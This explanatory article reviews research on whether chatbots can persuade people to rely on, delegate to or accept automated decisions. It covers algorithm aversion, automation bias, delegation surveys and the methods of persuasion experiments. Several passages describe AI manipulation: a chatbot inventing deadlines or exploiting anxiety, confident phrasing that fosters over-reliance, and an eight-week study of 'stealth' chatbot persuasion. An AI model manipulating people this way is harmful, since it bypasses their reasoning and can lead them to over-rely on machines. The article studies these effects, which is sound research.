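# Whether language models can persuade people to rely more on automated decisions

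## What it means to rely on automated decisions

Automated decision-making means that a machine makes a decision, or a recommendation that people normally follow, with little or no human judgement. Banks use automated systems to score loan applications, and brokers use them to trade shares. Unlike those systems, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can discuss a decision with the person it affects and argue for leaving it to a machine. Psychologists have studied for decades how people treat a machine's advice, and researchers have more recently begun to measure how much a conversation with a model changes someone's opinions.

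Suppose a woman tells a chatbot her age, her income and when she will need her savings, and it recommends a cheap fund that tracks the whole stock market. *Reliance* is acting on a machine's output in a particular decision, as she does if she buys the fund because of the recommendation. *Delegation* is handing over decisions before knowing what the machine will decide, as she does if she gives an app permission to choose her funds from now on. *Acceptance* is the opinion that machines should make a given kind of decision, such as the view that pension schemes should let software choose funds for all their members. She can hold that opinion even if her own money isn't involved.

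A saver might follow an app's investment advice, let the app invest for her, or want everyone to use such software, and she can do any one of these without the others. She might buy the fund the app recommends after checking the fees herself, but refuse to give the app access to her account. She might let it invest for her because investing bores her, but think it wrong to impose software on people who would rather talk to an adviser. Or she might favour software for everyone because she thinks most savers choose badly, but keep picking her own shares because she enjoys it.

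*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) cites earlier work by Himmelstein and Budescu in which people's stated preference for human advice did not predict whether they used it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and points out that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. So an experiment in which a chatbot makes people view automated decisions more favourably does not show that they will follow one.

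### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is communication that aims to influence what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning.

Suppose the saver prefers a fund that charges 1.5% a year, and the chatbot points out that the index fund charges 0.2%. On £10,000 growing at 5% a year before fees, the difference comes to about £5,600 over twenty years. The chatbot shows the calculation and says where she can look up the fees. This is persuasion without manipulation, because she can follow the reasoning and check the figures. Even if the index fund were the better choice, the chatbot would be manipulating her if it invented a midnight deadline, or kept bringing up money she once lost until she was too anxious to compare anything.

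Many cases fall in between. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a model's confident phrasing, its citations and its tendency to agree with the user can lead people to mistake polish for reliability. A confident tone is not a lie, and human advisers have one too, but it gives the saver no reason to prefer one fund over another. If it stops her from checking the fees, it has partly taken the place of an argument. It is hard to tell from a transcript alone whether this has happened.

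### When more reliance is a gain

*Appropriate reliance* means following automated advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and Ibrahim and colleagues also include delegating a decision that the person should have made. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that was right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could be fatal for the patient.

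Relying more on a machine can help or hurt a person, depending on which of them chooses better. As a made-up example, if the saver would choose well in 60 cases out of 100 on her own and the machine would in 80, switching from never following it to always following it would give her 20 more good decisions. If the machine would choose well in only 45, the same switch would give her 15 fewer. A conversation that persuades her to follow the machine could have either effect, however strong its argument is.

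There is disagreement about what "appropriate" reliance should mean. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experiments on the subject, hold that a person who follows an accurate system every time is merely complying with it, because appropriate reliance requires telling its good advice from its bad. This standard is sensible, since someone who can spot the 20 bad recommendations will make better decisions than she or the machine would alone. But many people can't spot them, and their best available policy is to always follow the better decider. That policy can fail if the machine gets worse or if they face a kind of question it handles badly. Experimenters measure appropriate reliance in several competing ways.

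All of these scores require a known correct answer. A medical diagnosis usually has one, at least eventually. Ibrahim and colleagues note that life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements often don't, which makes over-reliance harder to detect. Acceptance is even harder to score against a correct answer. Whether software should choose pension funds for everyone depends partly on its accuracy, but also on who is responsible for mistakes and whether people may opt out, which accuracy scores don't measure.

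### Where people start from

A persuader's task depends on what people think beforehand. Three older findings shape most discussion of this, and all of them predate today's chatbots.

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's, even where the algorithm does better. The classic demonstration is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers and tried to forecast how well real students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. Others made 15 forecasts of their own, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

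The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in all five studies. People's average error was 15 to 29% larger than the model's on the student task, and 90 to 97% larger on another task about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who saw both the model and a human make forecasts, although 610 of these 741 people (82%) had seen the model do better. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model in every study that tested this, while seeing a human's larger mistakes mostly did not change confidence in the human.

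Dietvorst's five studies show that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make errors. The finding has since been interpreted too broadly, as a general dislike of machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that the people in Dietvorst's control groups, who had seen no forecasts, chose the algorithm more often than the human.

Logg and colleagues named the opposite tendency *algorithm appreciation*, which means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same second estimate of 163 pounds (the truth was 164), and let them revise their guesses. People who believed the estimate came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for people who believed it came from other participants. The effect weakened when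 people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement, and among people who make forecasts for a living. These professionals relied less on the algorithm, which made them less accurate.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. The classic evidence comes from aviation. Researchers gave pilots a false automated alert to shut down an engine, and every pilot who received it did so. In interviews, they insisted that they would never shut down an engine in response to such an alert and would only have reduced its power to idle.

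These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies put people in different situations. The photograph experiment compared two outside sources of advice, and participants had not seen either one fail. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most were choosing between it and their own judgement. The pilots were busy and already had the machine in the cockpit. When a chatbot argues for automated decisions, people might therefore be already willing or quite resistant, depending on what they have seen the machine do and whether it would replace their own judgement or someone else's.

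### What people would hand over and what they would keep

Early surveys found people reluctant to give machines full control. When Lubars and Tan asked about 100 tasks in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019), people strongly preferred arrangements in which a human leads and the machine helps. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law-journal article, however, found that people often preferred that an algorithm decide, especially when it offered them some benefit over the human. Costs and benefits affected their preferences more than relative accuracy did, and they tended to stick with whichever decision-maker was the default.

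*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026 about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area by how much of it they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), if the AI could do the task completely.

| Area of life | Average share people would hand over (0–4) |
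| --- | --- |
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

The averages are similar except in mental health, but individual answers varied widely. In personal finance, 17.0% of answers were for delegating the entire task to the AI and 18.7% were for delegating none of it. In mental health, the figures were 10.0% and 31.8%. Across all 2,601 answers, they were 15.0% and 16.0%.

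Wheeler and colleagues also asked people to describe in their own words how they would want the AI to work. Of 2,156 usable answers, 48.0% asked the AI to do the task itself, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration, and 25.6% asked for both. The paper describes this as a preference for "bounded autonomy", where the AI does much of the work and the person makes the final decision. One respondent wanted an agent that would find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". This interpretation is plausible, but only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a veto. People who wanted no AI involvement never saw the question, though, so the most cautious views are missing.

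Of the factors in the survey, trust in the AI was the most closely associated with willingness to delegate. Each additional point on the five-point trust scale was associated with a rise of about 0.47 points in the share people would hand over, after adjustment for the other factors. Privacy concern had no detectable association with delegation after the same kind of adjustment. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports a similar pattern in delegation choices on grammar, travel and image-recognition tasks, where people who believed more strongly that the AI would be correct delegated more. These correlations make beliefs about accuracy an obvious target for a persuader, but they don't show that persuading someone to trust the AI more would increase delegation, since people may trust it on the very tasks they already wanted to hand over.

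The survey probably overstates the general public's willingness to delegate tasks to AI. Every respondent had used AI before, 61.9% felt positive about it, and the tasks were hypothetical, so no one faced the consequences of an agent's mistakes. The questions were also about people's own affairs, so the answers don't show whether someone who would let an AI book her flights would also let one decide other people's benefit claims.

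Many of these choices involve a trade-off between control and results. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes the adoption of AI help in negotiations in these terms, and Schaap and colleagues tested the trade-off in three experiments with 211, 210 and 210 people. (These samples add up to 631, but their abstract gives a total of 841.) Participants compared a human expert with an algorithm. Each either left the final decision to the participant or took it away, and each offered either a good result or a poor one. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

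In the first experiment, participants considered a stock-market investment. Raising the algorithm's promised return from 3% to 21% moved their average preference from 2.57 to 4.97, while letting them keep the final say over the algorithm moved it only from 3.49 to 3.99. In the second experiment, people had a real £1 to invest, and having the final say made no significant difference. Neither experiment found a general preference for the human or for the algorithm.

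The results were different for dating, where the algorithm or the human expert picked a romantic match with a stated accuracy of 75% or 95%. Keeping the final say raised people's preference for the algorithm from 2.66 to 4.36, more than the higher accuracy did (2.89 to 4.19). Overall, people slightly preferred the human. Schaap and colleagues conclude that people weigh control against results differently in different parts of life, which fits the low figure for emotional support in the 2026 survey.

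How much more people care about results than control is less certain, because it depends on the amounts on offer. The gap between a 21% return and a 3% return is far larger than most investors will ever be offered, and giving up control over a single pound matters little to anyone. The woman choosing a fund might well want to keep the final say if giving it up raised her return only from 7% to 8% and all her savings were at stake.

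## How experiments measure a change of mind and a change in reliance

Surveys like these record what people prefer at one moment. To learn whether a conversation changes those preferences, researchers run experiments in which they randomly assign people to have the conversation or not. The main examples so far concern political opinions, but the same method would work for opinions about whether machines should make a given kind of decision.

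### From the first rating to the last

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 UK adults. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and turned away anyone who failed a short writing test. Each participant drew a political issue at random, rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing.

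A computer then assigned people at random, most of them to a conversation with a language model instructed to argue for a fixed position. Those in the conversation had to complete at least two turns to be paid and could continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns, or nine minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the same statements again.

Random assignment makes the groups nearly alike in age, politics and everything else, provided they are large. If their final ratings differ, the cause is the conversation or chance. The *persuasive effect* is therefore:

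persuasive effect = treated group's average final rating − control group's average final rating

Suppose researchers ask people how far they agree that "AI should decide benefit claims". Agreement rises from 35 to 44 in the treated group, which talks to a chatbot that argues for the idea, and from 35 to 37 in the control group. The persuasive effect is 44 − 37 = 7 points. The control group's 2-point rise is excluded because it happened without the argument, and the treated group would probably have risen by the same amount anyway. People may think harder the second time they see a question, or a news story may have moved everyone a little.

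Published figures don't always include this subtraction. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports that a chatbot "shifted attitudes by 12.6 points" among people who saw no warning about it. All 1,500 participants had the persuasive conversation, so 12.6 corresponds to the 9 in the example, not the 7. The design does properly measure the effect of a warning, because participants were randomly assigned to read or not read the chatbot's instructions, including its aim, beforehand. Among those who read them, support rose by only 6.3 points.

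Researchers ask for the first rating because adjusting for each person's starting point makes the estimate much more precise, though random assignment makes the groups comparable even without it. But people may remember their first answer and stick to it. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six well-known survey experiments with and without an earlier question, on three samples totalling 13,163 Americans. The effect was smaller with the earlier question in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and the median reduction was about a fifth. They still recommend asking it, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the reduction. If chatbot experiments behave the same way, their estimates are a little too low for this reason.

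People who quit partway through can also bias the results. If a chatbot annoys the people it fails to persuade and they leave, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants left after random assignment but before the final rating. The team repeated its analysis assuming that none of these people had changed their minds, and the main results held.

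A follow-up measures how much of the effect lasts. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month. At that rate, the 7 points in the invented example would shrink to about 3.

Experiments report their effects in different units, which makes them hard to compare at a glance. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), or 0.49 points on their five-point scale. It was 21 percentage points when they treated the answers to one question as votes for or against a payment of $1,500 a month. The last figure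 looks the largest partly because a small move across the middle of the scale counts as a changed vote.

### What the control group does instead

The size of an effect also depends on what the control group did while the treated group was talking. Suppose the benefit-claims experiment had three control groups, again with invented numbers:

| Group | First rating | Final rating | Persuasive chat's advantage |
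| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No conversation | 35 | 36 | 8 points |
| Chat about travel | 35 | 37 | 7 points |
| Written text with the same arguments | 35 | 42 | 2 points |
| Persuasive chat | 35 | 44 | – |

A comparison with people who had no conversation rules out changes caused by answering the same questions twice or by that week's news, but it can't separate the effect of the chatbot's argument from the effect of using a chatbot. Someone who has just had a fluent, friendly conversation with a chatbot may think better of AI whatever they discussed, which matters a good deal when the question is whether AI should make decisions.

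A control group that chats about something else helps show whether merely using a chatbot changes people's views. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to language models and gave each person a one-in-four chance of talking about travel instead of policy. They considered this control especially important because six of their twelve policy topics concerned chatbots. People who discussed a policy tended to change their views in the same direction as participants in earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public study an issue and debate it with one another. The travel group showed no detectable pattern like this, so chatbot use alone doesn't seem to explain the result.

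Hewitt and colleagues also report that opinions on US political questions moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This figure counts moves up and down alike, so it does not measure a persuasive effect and would be above zero even if the moves cancelled out exactly.

Using a written text as the control tests only whether conversation adds anything to the arguments themselves. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than reading a 200-word message it had written, an advantage of 41%. For the newer GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.60 points, or 52%. Some of the advantage may come from extra material, because a nine-minute conversation has room for many more facts than a 200-word message. A fairer test of conversation would give the control group a text as long and as detailed as the chat.

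### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants can often work out what an experiment is about, and some will give the answer they think the researcher wants. Psychologists and economists call this a *demand effect*. In the invented experiment, a person who has just listened to a chatbot praise automated benefit decisions can guess that the researchers want a higher rating. If she raises hers from 35 to 40 to be helpful, the average goes up even though her opinion hasn't changed. A control group that chats about travel doesn't feel this pressure, so subtracting its result doesn't remove the error.

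To find out how large this error can get, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) created it on purpose in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. They influenced what participants in 11 standard tasks believed the researchers wanted, and estimated bounds on the demand effect that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. They call typical demand effects "probably modest". That is fair when the effect being studied is large, but if answers about benefit claims had a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.13 standard deviations would be about 3 points, nearly half of the invented 7-point effect.

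Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, repeated five experimental designs with over 12,000 participants and got the same effects whether or not they told participants the purpose. A blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), relays a less reassuring explanation from another researcher, Sood, that the participants may not have taken in what they were told. A recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

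Chatbot experiments may be more exposed to demand effects than this literature suggests, because participants can hardly miss several minutes of argument. Velez and colleagues had another group spend eight weeks using a chatbot that slipped in arguments about basic income when the subject came up naturally. The effect was 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the open conversation. They attribute the gap to the arguments being rare and brief, since 40% of the group never saw one, and this must explain a large part of it. But people in the open conversation answered the same questions immediately before and after a chat that they rated as plainly trying to persuade them, so some of the 0.36 could be a demand effect. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

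### From ratings to actions

Researchers can guard against answers given only out of politeness by asking participants for something that takes more commitment than choosing a number on a scale. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, invited participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a persuasive chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the chat that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

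When a machine's advice is a number, the usual measure of reliance is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose the saver from the previous section thinks she will need £200,000 to retire. The chatbot recommends £300,000, and she raises her figure to £240,000. She has moved £40,000 of the £100,000 between her estimate and the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.4. Ignoring the advice would give 0, and adopting it completely would give 1. The 45% and 30% in Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment were averages of this measure.

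The formula can give extreme values when the first answer is close to the advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), people guessed how many beans were in a jar. One change from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544 produced a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues excluded weights above 5 or below −5. Averages can also mislead. Many people either adopt advice completely or ignore it, so an average weight of 0.5 might come from a group in which nobody moved halfway towards the advice.

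The measured rate of reliance also depends on how far people must move towards the advice to count as relying on it. In the bean task, people moved at least slightly towards the advice in 79.7% of trials, more than half of the way in 60.7%, and almost all of the way in 32.7%.

Measuring delegation needs a different procedure, because participants must choose before they see the machine's decision. Dietvorst's participants chose once, picking whose forecasts would determine their bonus. An experiment can also offer the choice case by case and measure the share delegated, so a participant who hands over 12 of 20 cases has delegated 60% of her decisions. To judge whether she delegated well, researchers need to know how she would have done on those 12 cases, which they can estimate by asking her to answer them anyway.

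### Reading an odds ratio

Studies of yes-or-no choices, such as whether to delegate, often report an *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't. In this invented example, 200 people decide whether to let software handle a benefit claim:

| Group | Delegated | Did not delegate | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasive chat | 60 | 40 | 60 ÷ 40 = 1.50 |
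| Chat about travel | 40 | 60 | 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 |

The odds ratio is 1.50 ÷ 0.67, or 2.25. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the conversation made no difference. People were 1.5 times as likely to delegate (60 people compared with 40), not 2.25 times, and the difference is 20 percentage points.

Readers can't judge the size of a change from an odds ratio without knowing the control group's share. If only 2% of the control group had delegated, the same ratio of 2.25 would mean a rise to about 4.4%. Researchers still use odds ratios because the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes produces them directly, so it helps to check the percentages for both groups.

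### Why right and wrong advice need separate counts

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately. They count only cases where a person's first answer differs from the machine's, since someone who already agrees has no different answer to switch to. The *switch rate* is the share of these cases in which the person changes to the machine's answer. The *over-reliance rate* is the switch rate when the machine is wrong. The *under-reliance rate* is the share of cases in which the person does not switch when the machine is right.

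Their experiments with doctors show why studies should measure both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. When doctors' trust in a diagnostic AI was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A hospital that tracked only how often doctors accepted wrong diagnoses would conclude that less trust is always better.

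Bo and colleagues tested three ways of making people more careful with a model's advice. They recruited 400 Americans and analysed the answers of 397. Each person answered two hard questions from the entrance test for US law schools and estimated the contents of two jars, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Correct answers earned a small bonus. The researchers made the advice on the law-school questions wrong about half the time. The experiment concerns how a particular recommendation affects a particular decision, since nobody in it heard an argument for relying on machines in general.

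One group saw the plain advice. Another saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted in red the words that the model had been least certain of. The last group got the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out what it implied. The law-school results were:

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio of the two |
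| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting reduced over-reliance, and so did leaving out the answer. Both reductions were statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would usually produce. But people in these groups also followed correct advice less often. Those drops could be due to chance, but they are large enough that the interventions may mostly have made people more reluctant to follow any advice. The disclaimer was the only intervention that significantly improved the ratio of correct to incorrect advice followed.

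The evidence that the disclaimer improved the ratio is weak. Its p-value was 0.04, which means chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. Bo and colleagues made 36 such comparisons across the two tasks without correcting for the number, so at the usual 5% threshold about two would look significant even if none of the interventions did anything. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio in the bean task. The ratio is also an odd target by itself, because someone who followed 10% of right advice and 2% of wrong advice would score 5, far better than any group in the table, despite rejecting nearly all the right advice.

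In the bean task, advice counted as helpful if it would bring a person's guess closer to the truth. Leaving out the final number cut the share of people who moved towards unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%, but it also cut the share who moved towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people didn't think the calculation was worth doing. If so, they were avoiding effort rather than judging the advice, which would explain why fewer people moved towards helpful advice too.

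These mistakes made people less accurate than they could have been. On the law-school questions, people across all four groups were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% of the time after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had followed the model whenever only it was right and kept their own answer whenever only they were right. Their confidence rose more after a wrong choice about the advice than after a right one, so asking how sure they felt would not have revealed who was making mistakes.

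## What happens when the conversation is about AI itself

Researchers have measured how much a chatbot can change people's opinions on basic income and on hundreds of political issues. Nobody seems to have published a similar randomised experiment in which a language model argues that machines should make more decisions in general. A journalist has asked ChatGPT to argue for outsourcing decisions, but that trial had only one participant and no control group.

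Existing experiments cover parts of this question. In some, people discussed AI with chatbots that weren't arguing for anything. In others, people worked for an algorithm, read texts about AI, or learned that a political opponent had appointed the human in charge. Almost all the results concern opinions and feelings, so they are much more relevant to acceptance than to reliance or delegation.

### Chatbots on the subject of chatbots

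Hewitt and colleagues came closest to testing a conversation about AI, because half of their topics were about how chatbots should behave. They told the six models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to keep their name and maker secret, but did not ask them to persuade anyone. After conversations averaging ten minutes, 43.8% of people said the conversation had changed their views on the chatbot questions, almost the same share as for US politics (44.0%).

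Ratings on the chatbot questions moved by an average of 1.30 points on the 0 to 10 scale, compared with 0.94 points for politics. People may hold their opinions about AI less firmly than their opinions about taxes and voting, or they may just answer unfamiliar questions less consistently. The match with deliberative polls held for the chatbot questions on their own (p = 0.01), which is better evidence of a real change.

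The 34 chatbot proposals covered topics such as how human-like a chatbot should be, which sources it should cite, and whether it should draw on a person's past conversations. None was about letting a machine make decisions. Someone could come to favour more personal chatbots and still want a human to decide benefit claims.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' UK experiments, the models argued for fixed positions, at least one of which involved an automated system. One of the ten statements in the first round of conversations was that the UK should allow police to use live facial recognition in public spaces. That round had about 22,000 persuasive conversations, so roughly 2,200 people should have heard a model argue for this statement. The main results average all the issues together, so they don't measure how well this argument worked. Facial recognition is also a borderline case of automated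 decision-making, because an officer still decides whether to stop the person the system has flagged.

Later rounds used 697 statements, drawn partly from a list of 90 policy areas that included "AI regulation and ethics". Supporting AI regulation is different from accepting decisions made by AI. Even if several of the statements concerned AI in public services, there would be little data on them. Each statement had about 100 persuasive conversations on average but only about 8 control chats, so five statements together would have a control group of about 40 people.

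### Working for an algorithm

People might come to accept automated decisions simply by getting used to them. Two researchers tested this in 2023 with American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The plan they registered before collecting any data, *The Evolving Politics of using AI-based Algorithms in Public Policy* (2023), lists eight public decisions that an algorithm could make in place of a human, including granting parole, distributing food stamps, approving immigrant visas, and choosing where police patrol and where street lights go.

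The researchers first asked workers for their views on such decisions, then offered them a second job. One version paid $1 and the other $3, and the better-paid one supposedly suited people who could see the bigger picture. Three days later, workers who took up the offer were told which version they had got and whether an algorithm or a named member of staff had chosen them for it. In fact, chance determined both, and everyone did the same work. Four to seven days after that, what looked like a different employer asked for their views on the eight public decisions. Of the 2,375 workers invited, 1,502 completed this last survey.

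People with an algorithm as a boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort than people with a human boss. One worker complained, "Algorithms have bugs sometimes. It's not my fault". But the two groups' views on automated public decisions did not differ detectably, whether or not people had got the job they wanted.

This null result is fairly convincing. Most workers remembered who had assigned them, including 73% of those assigned by the algorithm. The largest estimate of the effect was 0.010 on the researchers' index of opinions, and its margin of error extends up to about 0.025. Reading positive comments about AI in the same experiment moved the index by about 0.044. So if having an algorithmic boss made people more favourable, the effect was probably at most slightly more than half that of the comments.

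One job assignment is weak experience, though. People may have seen no connection between missing out on $2 and parole, and a saver who has watched an app manage her pension well for ten years has better grounds for trusting software with other people's pensions. Still, the result suggests that a model arguing for automated decisions would have to explain why people's experience with algorithms is relevant to the decision in question, rather than just remind them that they already live with algorithms.

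### Talking to a chatbot for the first time

Talking to a chatbot gives people experience of AI, whatever the chatbot argues. In April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues randomly assigned 220 people to have either a short conversation with one based on GPT-3.5 or no conversation (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, 2025). Those who talked to the chatbot feared it less and enjoyed it more, but also took a more critical and realistic view of its abilities.

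Their fear of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine fell too, but their fear of it in more abstract or speculative areas did not, and they became no more hopeful about what AI could do for society. These null results are weaker evidence than the one about algorithmic bosses. If the two groups were equal in size, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the 0.36 that Velez and colleagues found for an openly persuasive chat about basic income. Schmidt and colleagues could easily have missed a smaller change in feelings about AI in government.

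Merely chatting made people less afraid of medical AI, so a test of a persuasive chat about it would need a control group that chats about something else, such as travel.

Experience with AI may have more influence when the next decision is of the same kind. In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people recalled an emotional experience, chose between an AI and a human listener, and then texted for five minutes with a listener assigned at random, regardless of their choice. The conversations shifted preferences even among people who had not chosen the AI. A good talk with a chatbot could therefore make someone more willing to confide in one again, but that is very different from wanting one to decide parole cases.

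### What reading about AI changes

The Mechanical Turk workers' job was also part of the experiment. They read eight expert comments and rated how positive or negative each was. Workers were randomly assigned comments about either AI or fashion, with seven of the eight either positive or negative. One positive comment said that AI might judge more consistently than people, who can be tired or emotional. A negative one warned that a system could discriminate by race even without data on race, because it would still use factors like low-income neighbourhoods.

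Workers who had read the positive comments about AI were more favourable to automated public decisions several days later. Their support for letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building was 12 percentage points higher than that of workers who had read about fashion. Among those who had read the negative comments, support was 8 points lower. Opinions also shifted on food stamps and homeless shelters, but hardly at all on parole or restraining orders, where support had been lowest to begin with.

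The registered plan contained rival predictions about who would change their minds. People might follow the information whatever they thought before, follow it only when it agreed with them, or ignore it. The first prediction fitted the results best. Sceptics became more favourable after reading positive comments, and people who started out favourable became less so after reading negative ones.

This is the best available evidence that arguments can raise acceptance of automated decisions. The delay and the apparent change of employer make it unlikely that the workers were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The main reason for caution is the study's age. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT in early 2023, and people who have since formed firmer views about AI may be harder to persuade.

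Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested how far the effect of such information spreads to other opinions. They gave 2,142 Americans a short text about how AI can save energy, a text about how much energy it uses, or no text. People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), and answered questions about policy and their own plans. The table shows how the average answers differed from the control group's:

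| Question | After the positive text | After the negative text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | +1.8 | −10.5 |
| Own future use of AI | −0.6 | −9.3 |

The positive text had large effects on the belief it addressed and on support for subsidizing the kind of technology it described, but little or no effect on broader questions. Brodeur and colleagues list lower support for regulation among its effects, but that result misses the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.069), even on a one-sided test, which makes the threshold easier to reach. The change was also small, at 4 or 5 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

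The negative text had broader effects, lowering both people's expectations for humanity and their intention to use AI. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, by contrast, positive information had the stronger effect. The wording may explain the difference, since the positive text about energy was mostly about buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general. Either way, a model that convinced people that AI saves energy would probably do little to make them accept automated benefit decisions unless it also discussed those decisions.

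In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked about 1,200 people in the UK to read three short descriptions of how the state handles tax, welfare benefits and bail. In some versions, human officials did the work, while in others, AI took over routine tasks and brought clear benefits. Three further versions described the same benefits but added a risk: that the government could no longer manage without AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

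Reading about the benefits alone raised average trust in the government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised people's feeling that they were losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Adding any one of the risks raised that feeling to about 5.4 and brought trust below the level for human officials. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI, even though they had also read about the benefits.

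Of the people who read about human officials, 45.4% wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 23% of those who read only about AI's benefits. The second group had just read about a state that already used AI for these tasks, so many of them may have thought it was now using enough. The lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily show a backlash against AI. Wuttke and colleagues interpret it in a similar way.

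*Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a poll by the consultancy Teneo, also found that an argument about shorter waiting times and other improvements to public services raised UK support for AI from 45% to 56%. This figure deserves little weight because Teneo advises companies on communication and so has an interest in showing that communication works. Teneo also highlighted the argument that performed best, and the top result in any test is usually partly due to luck.

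### When a political opponent is in charge

An argument for automating a decision can also be an argument against the people who make it now. In the summer of 2024, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (*Ad Machina*, 2025) asked about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the base interest rate in place of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. President Trump, a Republican, had appointed the bank's chair, Jerome Powell, and President Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully present Powell as either party's choice.

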